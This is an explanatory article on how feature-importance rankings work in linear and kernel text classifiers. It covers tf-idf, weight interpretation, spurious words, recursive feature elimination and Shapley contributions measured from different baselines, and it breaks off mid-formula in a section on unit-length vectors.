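# Feature-importance rankings in linear and kernel text classifiers: global and local interpretation

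## What are linear and kernel text classifiers, and what in them can be ranked?

A text classifier learns from documents that people have labelled to sort new ones into categories, such as positive and negative reviews or spam and ordinary mail. A linear text classifier gives each word a numerical weight and adds up the weights of the words in a document to reach a decision. Anyone can rank the words by weight, and many researchers read the resulting list as a description of what the classifier has learned. A kernel text classifier instead compares a new document with the documents in its training set, and it does not directly produce such a list.

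Linear classifiers are an old technique still used alongside large language models, mostly as a baseline that takes little compute. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, argued that they compete well on many text collections and help to check whether a larger model's result is acceptable. The gap between a linear model and a neural network can be small. In *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish text, a linear model scored 0.868 (averaged over the categories) against 0.911 for a fine-tuned neural network, and 0.462 against 0.496 on a test set from a different source. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) compares four prompted language models with linear models that have up to 100,000 features. A ranking of 100,000 features is too long to read, so in practice people look at the top of it.

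### From a document to a vector

Both kinds of classifier need numbers as input. Text is usually converted into a bag of words, which fixes a vocabulary, gives each word one position in a list of numbers (a vector), and records in that position whether, or how often, the word occurs. Each position is a feature. The conversion discards word order, so "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?", an example from *Feature extraction* in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, receive identical vectors. Adding pairs of neighbouring words as features restores some of the word order, because the pair "is this" occurs only in the question. The classifier ignores words that never occur in the training documents, because they have no position in the vector.

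Most entries of such a vector are zero. By scikit-learn's estimate, 10,000 short texts such as emails use about 100,000 different words in total, while each text uses only 100 to 1,000 of them.

The simplest value for a feature is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. A count records repetition as well. The third common choice, tf-idf, multiplies the count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. It comes from research on search engines, where Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, proposed that a match on a rare term should count for more than a match on a common one. Robertson, reviewing the idea in 2004, noted that people often call it a heuristic, and found good justification for it in the probabilistic theory of retrieval. In scikit-learn's default version the formula is

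tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t), where idf(t) = log((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in document d, n is the number of documents, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain t. The ones inside the fraction have the same effect as an extra document containing every word once, and they prevent division by zero. Some software uses other versions of the formula, so the values for the same collection can differ somewhat.

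The last step usually divides the vector by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), so that every document's vector has length 1 and a long document does not get large values merely for being long. The scikit-learn documentation gives an example with six documents and three words. The first document contains the first word three times and the third word once. The first word occurs in all six documents, so its idf is log(7/7) + 1 = 1. The third occurs in two, so its idf is log(7/3) + 1 ≈ 1.85. The first document's raw values are therefore 3, 0 and 1.85, which become 0.85, 0 and 0.52 after division by the vector's length.

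This division makes the value of each word depend on the other words in the document. Deleting the first word from the example raises the value of the third from 0.52 to 1, although its own count has not changed. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, a study of a method for explaining single predictions, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) name this as a difficulty for any analysis that removes words. Features that record only presence or absence avoid this problem, and scikit-learn's documentation also recommends considering them for very short texts, where tf-idf values tend to be noisy.

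### The linear score

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results:

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The vector x represents the document, w holds the weights, and b is a constant called the bias. The classifier assigns one class if the score is above zero and the other class otherwise. With more than two classes, it is common to train one such classifier per class against all the rest, so each class has its own weights and ranking.

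The running example is an invented sentiment classifier with b = 0 and four features. Each feature is 1 if its word is present in a review and 0 if not. A positive score means a positive review. The words occur independently.

| Word | Weight | Share of reviews containing it |
|---|---|---|
| superb | +2.4 | 1% |
| boring | −1.8 | 5% |
| good | +0.9 | 30% |
| film | +0.2 | 60% |

A review that contains "good", "film" and "boring" scores 0.9 + 0.2 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the classifier classifies it as negative. This score has no bias term. The software library LIBLINEAR also omits the bias by default, because it makes little difference to performance when there are many features.

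The weights come from training. Fan, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *LIBLINEAR*, give a common form for the two most popular methods, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM). Let y be +1 for a positive training document and −1 for a negative one. Training then looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

½ Σ wⱼ² + C Σ loss(yᵢ, s(xᵢ))

The first sum runs over the features and penalises large weights, and the second runs over the training documents and penalises mistakes. The user chooses the number C, which sets the balance between them.

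Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + e^(−ys)), and the SVM uses max(0, 1 − ys) or its square. Take a review whose only known word is "superb", with a score of 2.4. If its label is positive, the logistic loss is about 0.09 and the unsquared SVM loss is 0. If its label is negative, the losses are about 2.5 and 3.4. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so every training document has some influence on the weights. The SVM loss is zero for any document that the classifier gets right by a margin of at least 1, and removing documents with a margin of more than 1 from the training set would not change the result. Logistic regression also turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.92 for this review.

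The penalty on squared weights is called the L2 or ridge penalty. The main alternative, the L1 or lasso penalty, replaces ½ Σ wⱼ² with Σ |wⱼ|. The L2 penalty pushes a weight toward zero with a force proportional to the weight's size, so the force fades as the weight shrinks, and the weight seldom reaches exactly zero. The L1 penalty pushes with the same force however small the weight is. Many words therefore get a weight of exactly zero, because moving their weights away from zero would not reduce the loss fast enough to overcome that force.

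An L1 classifier thus produces a much shorter ranking. Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009) warn in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* that the features left out are not necessarily unimportant, since a different selection, possibly with no features in common, may predict equally well.

### The kernel score

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two documents are by taking their inner product after a mapping Φ turns each into a new feature vector: k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′). The program never has to write out the new vectors, which can be enormous. Lodhi, Saunders and colleagues (2002), in *Text Classification using String Kernels*, give the polynomial kernel as an example. It adds a constant c to an existing kernel and raises the result to a power p. With p = 2, its features include every product of two original features. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has about five billion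 such pairs, yet computing the kernel takes only one more addition and one more multiplication than the ordinary inner product. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features.

A kernel can compare documents by their characters instead of their words. Lodhi and colleagues built one that treats a document as a string of characters and counts the character sequences that two documents share, giving less weight to sequences with gaps. With two-character sequences, "cat" and "car" share only "c-a". The three-character sequence "c-a-r" occurs in both "card" and "custard", but it counts for less in "custard" because of the gap between "c" and "a". On a set of news stories, this kernel could outperform the bag of words, but it was too slow for large collections without an approximation.

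Whatever the kernel, the classifier's score has the form

s(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

To classify a new review, the program measures its similarity to each training review xᵢ, multiplies each similarity by that review's coefficient αᵢ, and adds up the results. Similarity to xᵢ counts towards the positive class if αᵢ is positive and against it if αᵢ is negative.

These coefficients belong to documents, so sorting them ranks the training reviews by influence but does not rank the words. Zien and colleagues state that the coefficients therefore cannot be used directly to interpret features. Whether one can recover word weights from the coefficients depends on the kernel. Fan and colleagues note that their library for linear classifiers stores w in the trained model, whereas LIBSVM, the related library for kernel classifiers, does not. They also report that training on more than 600,000 news articles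 takes a few seconds with the linear library and several hours with LIBSVM, which helps explain why linear classifiers are so common for text.

### Global rankings and local explanations

Research on explanation distinguishes global from local explainers. *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* (Setzu, Corbara and colleagues, 2023) defines a global explainer as one that describes a classifier's behaviour in general, and a local explainer as one that accounts for a specific prediction. A global ranking orders the features by their importance to the classifier across all documents. A local explanation identifies the features that produced one document's score, usually by giving each feature a contribution. For a linear classifier, the simplest such contribution is wⱼxⱼ.

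The global ranking of the invented classifier's words by absolute weight is "superb", "boring", "good", "film". A local explanation for the review that contains "good", "film" and "boring" lists contributions of −1.8 from "boring", +0.9 from "good" and +0.2 from "film". "Superb" ranks first globally but contributes nothing to this score because the review does not contain it.

Setzu and colleagues give an example of a word that contributes to both global and local explanations. Berti and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect the native language of people writing in English, and the misspelling "especial" received a large positive weight for Spanish, whose speakers tend to put an e before English words that begin with s. The weight is part of a global description of the classifier, and an occurrence of "especial" in a particular text is part of the explanation for why the classifier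 attributed that text to a Spanish speaker. Setzu and colleagues also say that the absolute value of a weight is proportional to the discriminative power of its feature, but whether that is right depends on how one defines discriminative power, or importance.

### Three meanings of "important"

"This word is important" can mean that the classifier uses the word, that the classifier would do worse without it, or that the word is associated with the class. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these meanings by asking when a feature would have no importance under each. They also consider a causal meaning, under which a feature matters if changing it would change the outcome. This meaning has little relevance to the sentiment example, because adding "superb" to a review does not change what the reviewer thought of the film.

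**The classifier uses the word.** In this sense, a feature is irrelevant if changing its value never changes the output, and its importance is the largest change in output it can cause while all other features stay fixed. For a linear score with 0/1 features, this is exactly |wⱼ|, so sorting the invented classifier's words by absolute weight correctly ranks them by how far each can move the score. This ranking does not use the reviews' true labels.

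**The classifier would do worse without the word.** This kind of importance depends on the labels. Raskutti and colleagues compare the lowest expected error that a given type of classifier can reach with and without the feature, which in practice means retraining. Permutation importance needs less computation. It keeps the trained classifier, shuffles the feature's values among the documents and measures how much the error grows. The two tests can rank features differently. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) applied both to one model of daily bicycle rentals. Four features appeared in the top six under both tests, but in a different order.

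A word's weight is a poor guide to how much it affects the classifier's performance. For example, about 40% of reviews contain "film" and none of the other three words (0.60 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.70). These reviews score +0.2, so the classifier calls them positive. Without "film" they would score 0 and count as negative. "Film" therefore decides their label despite having the smallest weight, although the tiny vocabulary exaggerates this effect. Whether the classifier would do worse without "film" depends on how many of these reviews are in fact positive, which can't be determined from the weights or word frequencies.

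**The word is associated with the class.** This is a fact about the documents and their labels, and doesn't depend on any classifier. A word has a marginal association with the class if its presence alone helps to predict the label, and a conditional association if it still helps once all the other features are known. Ewald and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who wants to know which biomarkers are related to a disease, and separately whether measuring a particular one is necessary when the others are available. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for computing feature importance, cautions that tests based on an increase in error measure a model's reliance on a feature, which is not the same as statistical dependence.

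The three meanings can give different results even in simple cases. Suppose that "hong" and "kong" always occur together, have no connection with sentiment, and have weights of +1 and −1. The classifier uses both words, but their contributions cancel in every review, so retraining without them would not increase the error. Shuffling "hong" alone would break the cancellation and could add errors, so permutation importance would pick out a word unrelated to the class. Ewald and colleagues prove the general point with a numerical version of this case, in which shuffling one of two identical features triples the squared error.

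A word can also be indispensable without any marginal association. For example, if a review is positive exactly when it contains either "not" or "good" but not both, and each word occurs independently in half of all reviews, then a review containing "good" has a 50% chance of being positive, yet the two words together determine the label. A linear classifier with only these two features cannot represent the rule. With a third feature for the presence of both words, it classifies every review correctly using weights of +1, +1 and −2 and a bias of −0.5. The third feature adds no information to the first two, so it has no conditional association with the class, but the linear classifier fails without it. A classifier with a polynomial kernel of degree 2 doesn't need it, because its features already include products of two words. Raskutti and colleagues use a feature and its square to make the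 same argument, that how much worse a classifier does without a feature depends on the type of classifier as well as on the data.

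## What does a ranking of weights show about the whole classifier?

### Reading a weight

The full list of weights, together with the bias, completely describes a linear classifier. A weight's sign shows whether the word moves the score towards the positive or the negative class, and its size shows how far.

In logistic regression, the size has an exact meaning. If p is the probability of the positive class, the score is the logarithm of the odds:

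s(x) = log(p / (1 − p))

Raising feature j by one unit, with all other features fixed, adds wⱼ to this logarithm and therefore multiplies the odds by e^(wⱼ). When a feature records only presence or absence, one unit is the difference between a review without the word and the same review with it. If the invented sentiment classifier is a logistic regression, its weights have these effects:

| Word | Weight | Effect on the odds that the review is positive |
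|---|---|---|
| superb | +2.4 | multiplies them by 11 |
| boring | −1.8 | divides them by 6 |
| good | +0.9 | multiplies them by 2.5 |
| film | +0.2 | multiplies them by 1.2 |

The table is sorted by absolute weight, which mixes words for the two classes. Another common format is two lists, which here would be "superb", "good" and "film" for positive reviews and "boring" for negative ones.

A word's effect on the probability depends on the rest of the review. Adding "boring" to a review that contains "good" and "film" lowers the probability of the positive class from 0.75 to 0.33. If the review also contains "superb", the same word lowers it only from 0.97 to 0.85, although the odds fall by a factor of six in both cases.

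The score of an SVM is not a log-odds, so only the sign and relative size of its weights are meaningful. When tf-idf vectors are scaled to length 1, a weight also can't be read as the effect of increasing one feature by one unit while the others stay fixed, because adding a word to a document changes the values of the other words in it.

When a separate classifier distinguishes each class from all the others, the meaning of a weight depends on what those other classes contain. Suppose a news collection has equal numbers of stories about politics, finance and sport, and "budget" occurs in 40% of the politics stories, 40% of the finance stories and 4% of the sport stories. A logistic regression with this word as its only feature, and no penalty on large weights, gives it +0.86 for politics, +0.86 for finance and −2.77 for sport. The weight is largest in absolute value for sport, where the word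 is rarest, and someone who reads only the most positive words for each class would miss that.

### Finding faults that accuracy hides

A list of influential words can reveal a fault that is not apparent from high test accuracy. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained an SVM to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel, like theirs, has no word weights to list, so they explained single posts with LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a small linear model to the changes in the classifier's output. The explanation of one post gave prominent weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the post headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. After the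 headers were removed, the classifier used the names of people who posted often.

The held-out posts had the same kinds of header and many of the same writers, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore collected 819 web pages for each class. The original classifier labelled only 57.3% of them correctly, little better than guessing. A version trained without many of the suspect features labelled 69.0% correctly. Its accuracy on the held-out newsgroup posts was lower, at 88.6%, so choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have favoured the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

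People needed little expertise to act on such lists. In another experiment, crowd workers with no background in machine learning saw ten posts with ten highlighted words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average. After three rounds of deletion and retraining, the classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

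### Spurious and genuine words

A linear classifier's weights can directly reveal suspect words. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a logistic regression on sentences from movie reviews. Words such as "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had large weights for the positive class, as did "boring" and "failure" for the negative class. But "spielberg" also had a large positive weight, and "seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger negative weight than "failure".

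The ranking describes the classifier accurately, because "spielberg" raises the score of every sentence that contains it. The word is associated with the class, since many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews. (Training can also give weight to a word with no such association, if it cancels noise in another word.) However, the name does not express approval, so the classifier may misclassify sentences about a bad Spielberg film. Wang and Culotta call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label, and spurious otherwise. The weights alone do not distinguish the two, so Wang and Culotta looked for other evidence.

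They began with the words whose absolute weight exceeded 1.0, or 0.7 in a set of tweets. For each sentence containing such a word, they removed the word and searched the sentences without it for the most similar context. They measured similarity by applying BERT, a neural network that turns text into vectors, to the five words on either side. For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, matched "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" matters to the label. A positive sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matched another positive sentence with "under the direction of kevin", which suggests that the name does not matter.

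The estimated effect of word w is the average difference between the labels in its N pairs:

τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

Here s is a sentence with the word, s* is its match, and the labels are +1 and −1. If both sentences have the same label, the pair contributes 0. If the label changes from positive to negative when the word is replaced, the pair contributes 2.

Some words have no close matches, which makes this estimate unreliable for them. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to separate spurious words from genuine ones. Its features included the estimated effect, the quality of the matches and the word's original weight. Two people labelled the training words and agreed on 96% of them.

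The study covered two sentiment tasks and two tasks of detecting toxic language:

| Dataset | Texts | Words above the threshold | Labelled spurious | Labelled genuine | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 10,662 | 366 | 90 | 174 | 0.776 |
| Kindle book reviews | 20,232 | 270 | 119 | 100 | 0.657 |
| Wikipedia comments | 15,216 | 329 | 40 | 73 | 0.823 |
| Tweets | 6,774 | 341 | 72 | 45 | 0.686 |

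AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the word classifier rates a randomly chosen spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the results are useful but far from reliable. They came from 200 to 300 labelled words per sentiment dataset and just over 100 per toxicity dataset, where only toxic words were of interest. A word classifier trained on one dataset also worked on the other for the same task, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.74.

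All 713 labelled words had large weights, but the annotators judged 321 of them (45%) to be spurious. The share ranged from 34% for movie reviews to 62% for tweets. These words may not be a representative sample, but a large weight seems to be weak evidence that a word expresses what the class is about.

Wang and Culotta then removed words from the document classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They tested the classifiers separately on sentences where spurious words mislead the classifier, such as a negative sentence containing "spielberg", and on sentences where spurious words help. On the first group, AUC rose by up to 20 points for movie reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews, and accuracy rose by up to 20 points for Wikipedia comments and 30 for tweets. On the second group, AUC fell by about 20 points in both sentiment datasets. The second group was larger, so overall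 performance on the sentiment tasks gradually fell. Whether to delete "spielberg" therefore depends on whether future reviews will resemble the training data.

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) later changed the training data instead of deleting words. They again started from words with large weights, and kept a word if another of these words appeared in a nearly identical context with the opposite label, as in "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book." Human annotators accepted 27 of the 32 words selected for movie reviews and 19 of the 23 selected for Kindle reviews. A program then replaced these words with their antonyms throughout the training texts, reversed the labels and added the new texts to the old ones.

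A Kindle review in the original data reads "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". The altered copy replaces "boring" with "interesting", which makes it a positive review that still contains "free", a word common in negative reviews. Training on both the original and altered reviews moved the weight of "free" from −1.41 to −0.92. The weight of "awesome" rose from 0.58 to 1.84, and the weight of "terrible" fell from −1.28 to −2.34.

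To test the classifiers, people edited the test reviews as little as possible so that the correct label was reversed. The table gives accuracy in per cent for full-length movie reviews and for sentences from Kindle reviews:

| Training data | Movies, original | Movies, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Plus antonym texts, words found automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
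| Plus antonym texts, words chosen by people | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |

The people in the last row chose fewer than 300 words per dataset from the whole vocabulary. As with deletion, results improved on the altered texts but got somewhat worse on the original ones. As an alternative, Wang and Culotta tried five strengths of the L2 penalty on the original training data, but none improved accuracy on the edited reviews by more than about two points over the default. Many spurious words correlate so strongly with the class that a penalty on large weights does not remove their influence.

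### Do the top-ranked words carry the accuracy?

If large weights identify the words that a classifier needs, retraining it on those words alone should lose little accuracy. Brank, Grobelnik and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Feature Selection Using Linear Support Vector Machines*, using 118,924 Reuters news stories for training and 302,323 for testing. They treated each of 16 topics as a separate two-class problem, ranked the words by absolute SVM weight, and trained a new SVM on the top-ranked ones.

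The classifiers kept most of their performance when most of the words were removed. A training story contained about 88 different words on average, not counting very common and very rare ones. With 80 of these words left per story, the average F1 score was 69.0% (F1 combines the share of a topic's stories that the classifier finds with the share of its findings that are correct). With 20 words per story it was 67.0%, and with 5 it was 60.1%. To save memory, the rankings for the two smaller vocabularies came from SVMs trained on only a quarter and a sixteenth of the stories, so they were probably not the best rankings available.

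Brank and colleagues compared the weights with two ways of scoring each word separately. Information gain measures how much the presence or absence of a word reduces uncertainty about the topic, and it favours common words. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the word in stories on the topic with the odds in other stories, and it favours rare words that occur almost only in the topic. To leave an average of one word per story, they had to keep about 20 words by information gain but almost 1,300 by the odds ratio. The SVM ranking lay between the two and gave the best F1 scores, except when only about two words per story remained. SVMs trained on more stories ranked uncommon words higher, so a ranking depends on the amount of training data as well as its content.

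*Feature selection using linear classifier weights* (Mladenić, Brank and colleagues) combined different feature rankings with naive Bayes, the perceptron and the SVM. Selecting features by the weights of a linear SVM gave the best classification performance with all three methods, not only with the SVM itself.

Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, gave a mathematical argument for ranking by weight. Let J be the cost that training minimises. At the minimum, the first derivative of J is zero, so removing feature j by setting its weight to zero changes the cost by approximately

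½ (∂²J/∂wⱼ²) wⱼ²

For a linear SVM, Guyon and colleagues take J to be ½ Σ wⱼ², whose second derivative with respect to each weight is 1. Removing feature j then changes J by ½wⱼ², so ranking features by this change gives the same order as ranking them by absolute weight. The argument applies to removing one feature, and is a poor guide when many are removed at once, because the remaining weights would need to change. Guyon and colleagues therefore proposed recursive feature elimination, which removes the feature with the smallest squared weight, retrains the classifier and repeats. To save time, it can remove many features per round.

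Guyon and colleagues tested recursive elimination on the activity of 7,129 genes in patients with two types of leukaemia, using 38 samples for training and 34 for testing. An SVM using all the genes classified 85% of the test samples correctly. With the best 16 or the best 8 genes it classified all of them correctly, and with the best 4 it classified 91% correctly. Ranking each gene by its own correlation with the type of leukaemia gave a best result of 97%, with 64 genes. One test sample accounts for about three percentage points here, and in Guyon and colleagues' test the difference in error rate between the two selections reached only 84% confidence, below the usual 95%. The two methods had at most a quarter of their top 16 genes in common. The genes with high individual correlations largely repeated the same information, whereas recursive elimination kept genes that complemented one another.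 Guyon and colleagues therefore warn that the last genes to remain are not necessarily the most relevant individually.

These experiments show that the top-ranked features can hold most of what a classifier needs, but not that the classifier relies on relevant evidence, since "Posting" would also have passed this test. Guyon and colleagues found the same problem in colon tissue samples. The tumours contained mostly epithelial cells, while the normal samples contained much more smooth muscle, so muscle genes could separate the two without any information about cancer. With 31 training samples, a muscle gene ranked first. With all 62 samples used for training, the highest-ranked muscle gene was 41st. The more varied data reduced the problem, but recognising it required knowledge of biology.

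### Lipton's objection

Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that whether a linear model is transparent depends on what transparency means. Many people consider linear models transparent because anyone can inspect their weights, but Lipton distinguishes three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp all of it and work through a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns training, for example whether it leads to a unique solution. Lipton accepts that linear models are more algorithmically transparent than neural networks. But they stop being simulatable when they have very many features, and stop being decomposable when those features are heavily processed. A compact neural network could then be more transparent than the linear model.

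A bag-of-words classifier with 100,000 features is hard to grasp as a whole, even though each word is easy to understand. A single prediction is easier to follow because only the words in that document count. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that users cannot be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, even if they can inspect every weight.

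Reading only the top of the ranking does not necessarily solve this. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) raises the problem of a model with a million features, where the evidence for a prediction is spread over all of them. In the invented sentiment classifier, a hundred further words with weights of +0.03 would together add 3.0 to the score, more than "superb" does, but none would appear near the top of the list. How serious this is depends on the task. The Reuters experiments suggest that a few strong words often contribute a lot to identifying the topic of a news story. In identifying an author, however, the evidence consists of many minor habits, such as the frequency of particular three-character sequences, as Setzu and colleagues explain. It is hard to single out a few that account for the decision.

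Using fewer features can make the other problem worse. Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, trained a logistic regression with only 17 features to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence either follows from the first or contradicts it, the model was 96% accurate, against 98% for RoBERTa, a much larger neural network. They describe the model as inherently interpretable, and a list of 17 weights is short enough to read. Some features are easy to grasp, such as those based on the relation between "woman" and "person". Others measure transfer entropy, a directional flow of information between numerical representations of the two sentences. The weight of such a feature still shows how the score changes when the feature rises by one unit, but few readers could say what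 change to a sentence pair would produce that rise.

Lipton also warns that weights are fragile even when every feature is easy to understand. In a model of flu risk, the weight of vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. If people at high risk are more likely to be vaccinated, vaccination can look harmful until the model includes those risk factors. Adding word pairs to a text classifier can have a similar effect. Without the pair "not good", the weight of "good" reflects both reviews that use the word as praise and reviews that negate it. Once the pair has its own weight, "good" can receive a larger positive weight from the same reviews and labels.

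## How does an explanation of one document differ from the ranking of weights?

A ranking of weights is the same for every document, while an explanation of one document also depends on which words the document contains and on the baseline used for comparison.

### Dividing one score among the words

The simplest measure of word j's contribution to a linear score is wⱼxⱼ. Setting xⱼ to zero while the other features stay fixed lowers the score by this amount.

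The invented sentiment classifier, whose vocabulary does not include "a" and "but", gives the review "a good film, but boring" a score of −0.7. "Boring" ranks first in the explanation of this score. "Superb" has the largest weight in the classifier but contributes nothing here, because it does not appear in the review.

When features are counts, a word's contribution also depends on how often it appears. In a review that uses "film" five times, the word adds 1.0 to the score, more than the 0.9 from a single "good", although the weight of "good" is more than four times as large.

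Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, used contributions of this kind to examine how a large language model, DeepSeek-R1, explained its own classifications. For each text, Patil multiplied each word's tf-idf value by its weight in a separate linear classifier, then divided the words into those that supported the predicted class and those that contradicted it. When the language model was right, its explanations included more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones than when it was wrong. Patil also deleted words from news articles and ran the language model again. Its accuracy was 84.8% without the top supporting words, 85.4% without randomly chosen words and 87.7% without the top contradicting words. Deleting the supporting words left accuracy only 0.6 percentage points lower than deleting random words, so the linear classifier's supporting words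 seem to be a rough guide at best to the words the language model's accuracy depends on.

### Measuring from the average document

The contribution wⱼxⱼ measures a document against an empty one, in which every feature is zero and the score is b. One can also measure it against the average document, in which each feature has its mean value x̄ⱼ. The contribution then becomes

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

For a feature that records presence or absence, the mean is the share of documents containing the word. The average score in the invented example is therefore 2.4 × 0.01 − 1.8 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.324. For the review above, the two kinds of contribution are:

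| Word | In the review? | Measured from an empty document | Measured from the average document |
|---|---|---|---|
| boring | yes | −1.8 | −1.71 |
| good | yes | +0.9 | +0.63 |
| film | yes | +0.2 | +0.08 |
| superb | no | 0 | −0.02 |
| Sum | | −0.7 | −1.02 |

The last column adds up to the gap between this review's score and the average score, −0.7 − 0.324 = −1.02.

These contributions are also the Shapley values of the score if the words occur independently. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. To apply it to a classifier, let v(S) be the expected score when one knows the values of only the features in the set S. With M features, the Shapley value of feature j is

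φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. The formula gives the average change in the expected score when one learns the value of feature j, taken over all possible orders of learning the features. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, note that it is the only division with four properties: the contributions add up to the total, features that always have equal effects get equal shares, a feature that never changes the expected score gets zero, and the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their contributions.

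For most models the calculation becomes impractical beyond about ten features, because M features form 2^M sets. It is much easier for a linear model with independent features. Feature j adds wⱼx̄ⱼ to the expected score before xⱼ is known and wⱼxⱼ afterwards. The change is wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) regardless of which other features are already known, so averaging over the orders in which the features become known makes no difference.

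In the example, the expected score starts at 0.324. The presence of "boring" lowers it to −1.386, then the presence of "good" raises it to −0.756 and that of "film" raises it to −0.676. Finally, the absence of "superb" lowers it to −0.7. Each word's effect on the score would be the same in any order.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the SHAP methods and included this formula as Linear SHAP, crediting it to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They print the starting value as b, which is correct only if the terms wⱼx̄ⱼ sum to zero. Aas and colleagues give the full expression, b + Σ wⱼx̄ⱼ. In the example, b is 0 and the full expression equals 0.324, so starting from b would give a final score of −1.02 instead of −0.7.

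### Why absent words contribute

"Superb" now has a contribution although the review does not contain it. The word adds 0.024 on average, so its absence contributes −0.024. The contribution of an absent word is −wⱼx̄ⱼ, which is large only if the word has a large weight and is common. The absence of "good" would contribute −0.27, over ten times as much as the absence of "superb", since 30% of reviews contain "good". The absence of "boring" contributes +0.09 in a review's favour.

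A review with none of the four words scores 0, the same as the empty document, so that baseline leaves no difference to explain. The review scores 0.324 below the average document, and all of that difference comes from the absent words.

*Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, an example in SHAP's documentation, applies the formula to film reviews with tf-idf features. It points out that absent words such as "bad" often matter as much as the words in the text. The contributions are in log-odds because they split the classifier's score rather than its probability.

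The choice of baseline can change how the words in a document rank. Suppose "witty" has a weight of +0.7 and appears in 1% of reviews. In a review with both words, "good" contributes more than "witty" when measured from an empty document (0.9 against 0.7) but less when measured from the average one (0.63 against 0.69). When the features are word counts, the sign can also change. If reviews use "film" three times on average, a review that uses it once gets +0.2 from the word when measured from an empty document and −0.4 when measured from the average one.

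The empty document is a suitable baseline for finding which words in the text produced the score, and the average document is suitable for finding why a review scored differently from others. However, an explanation that lists absent words may puzzle a reader who expected highlighted text.

Contributions measured from the average are also used outside text. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) fits a linear model to a whole table of data, then corrects it for each new case using the most similar training rows. Each case therefore has its own weights, and the contributions plus a baseline add up exactly to the score for each class. Eisenberg and colleagues caution that the contributions do not show how the features influenced the choice of similar rows or the fitted weights. An ordinary linear classifier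 does not have this limitation, because its weights are the same for every document.

When words are correlated, the Shapley values depend on whether one averages the unknown words over all documents or only over those that share the known words. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) examines this distinction for linear models. The simple formula holds when the average is over all documents.

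### Deleting a word from a unit-length vector

Subtracting a word's contribution gives the same result as deleting the word only if the deletion does not change the other features. This condition holds for presence and count features but not for tf-idf vectors scaled to length 1.

Suppose two words each have a weight of 1 and the document's vector is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. With b = 0, the words contribute 0.6 and 0.8, for a score of 1.4. Deleting the first word leaves (0, 0.8), which the program rescales to (0, 1). The score falls to 1.0, a drop of 0.4 rather than the 0.6 that the word contributed. Deleting the second word instead gives (1, 0), which also scores 1.0, so both deletions lower the score by 0.4 even though the words contribute different amounts.

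In general, if the classifier has no bias, deleting word j changes the score from s to

(s − wⱼxⱼ) / √(1 − xⱼ²)

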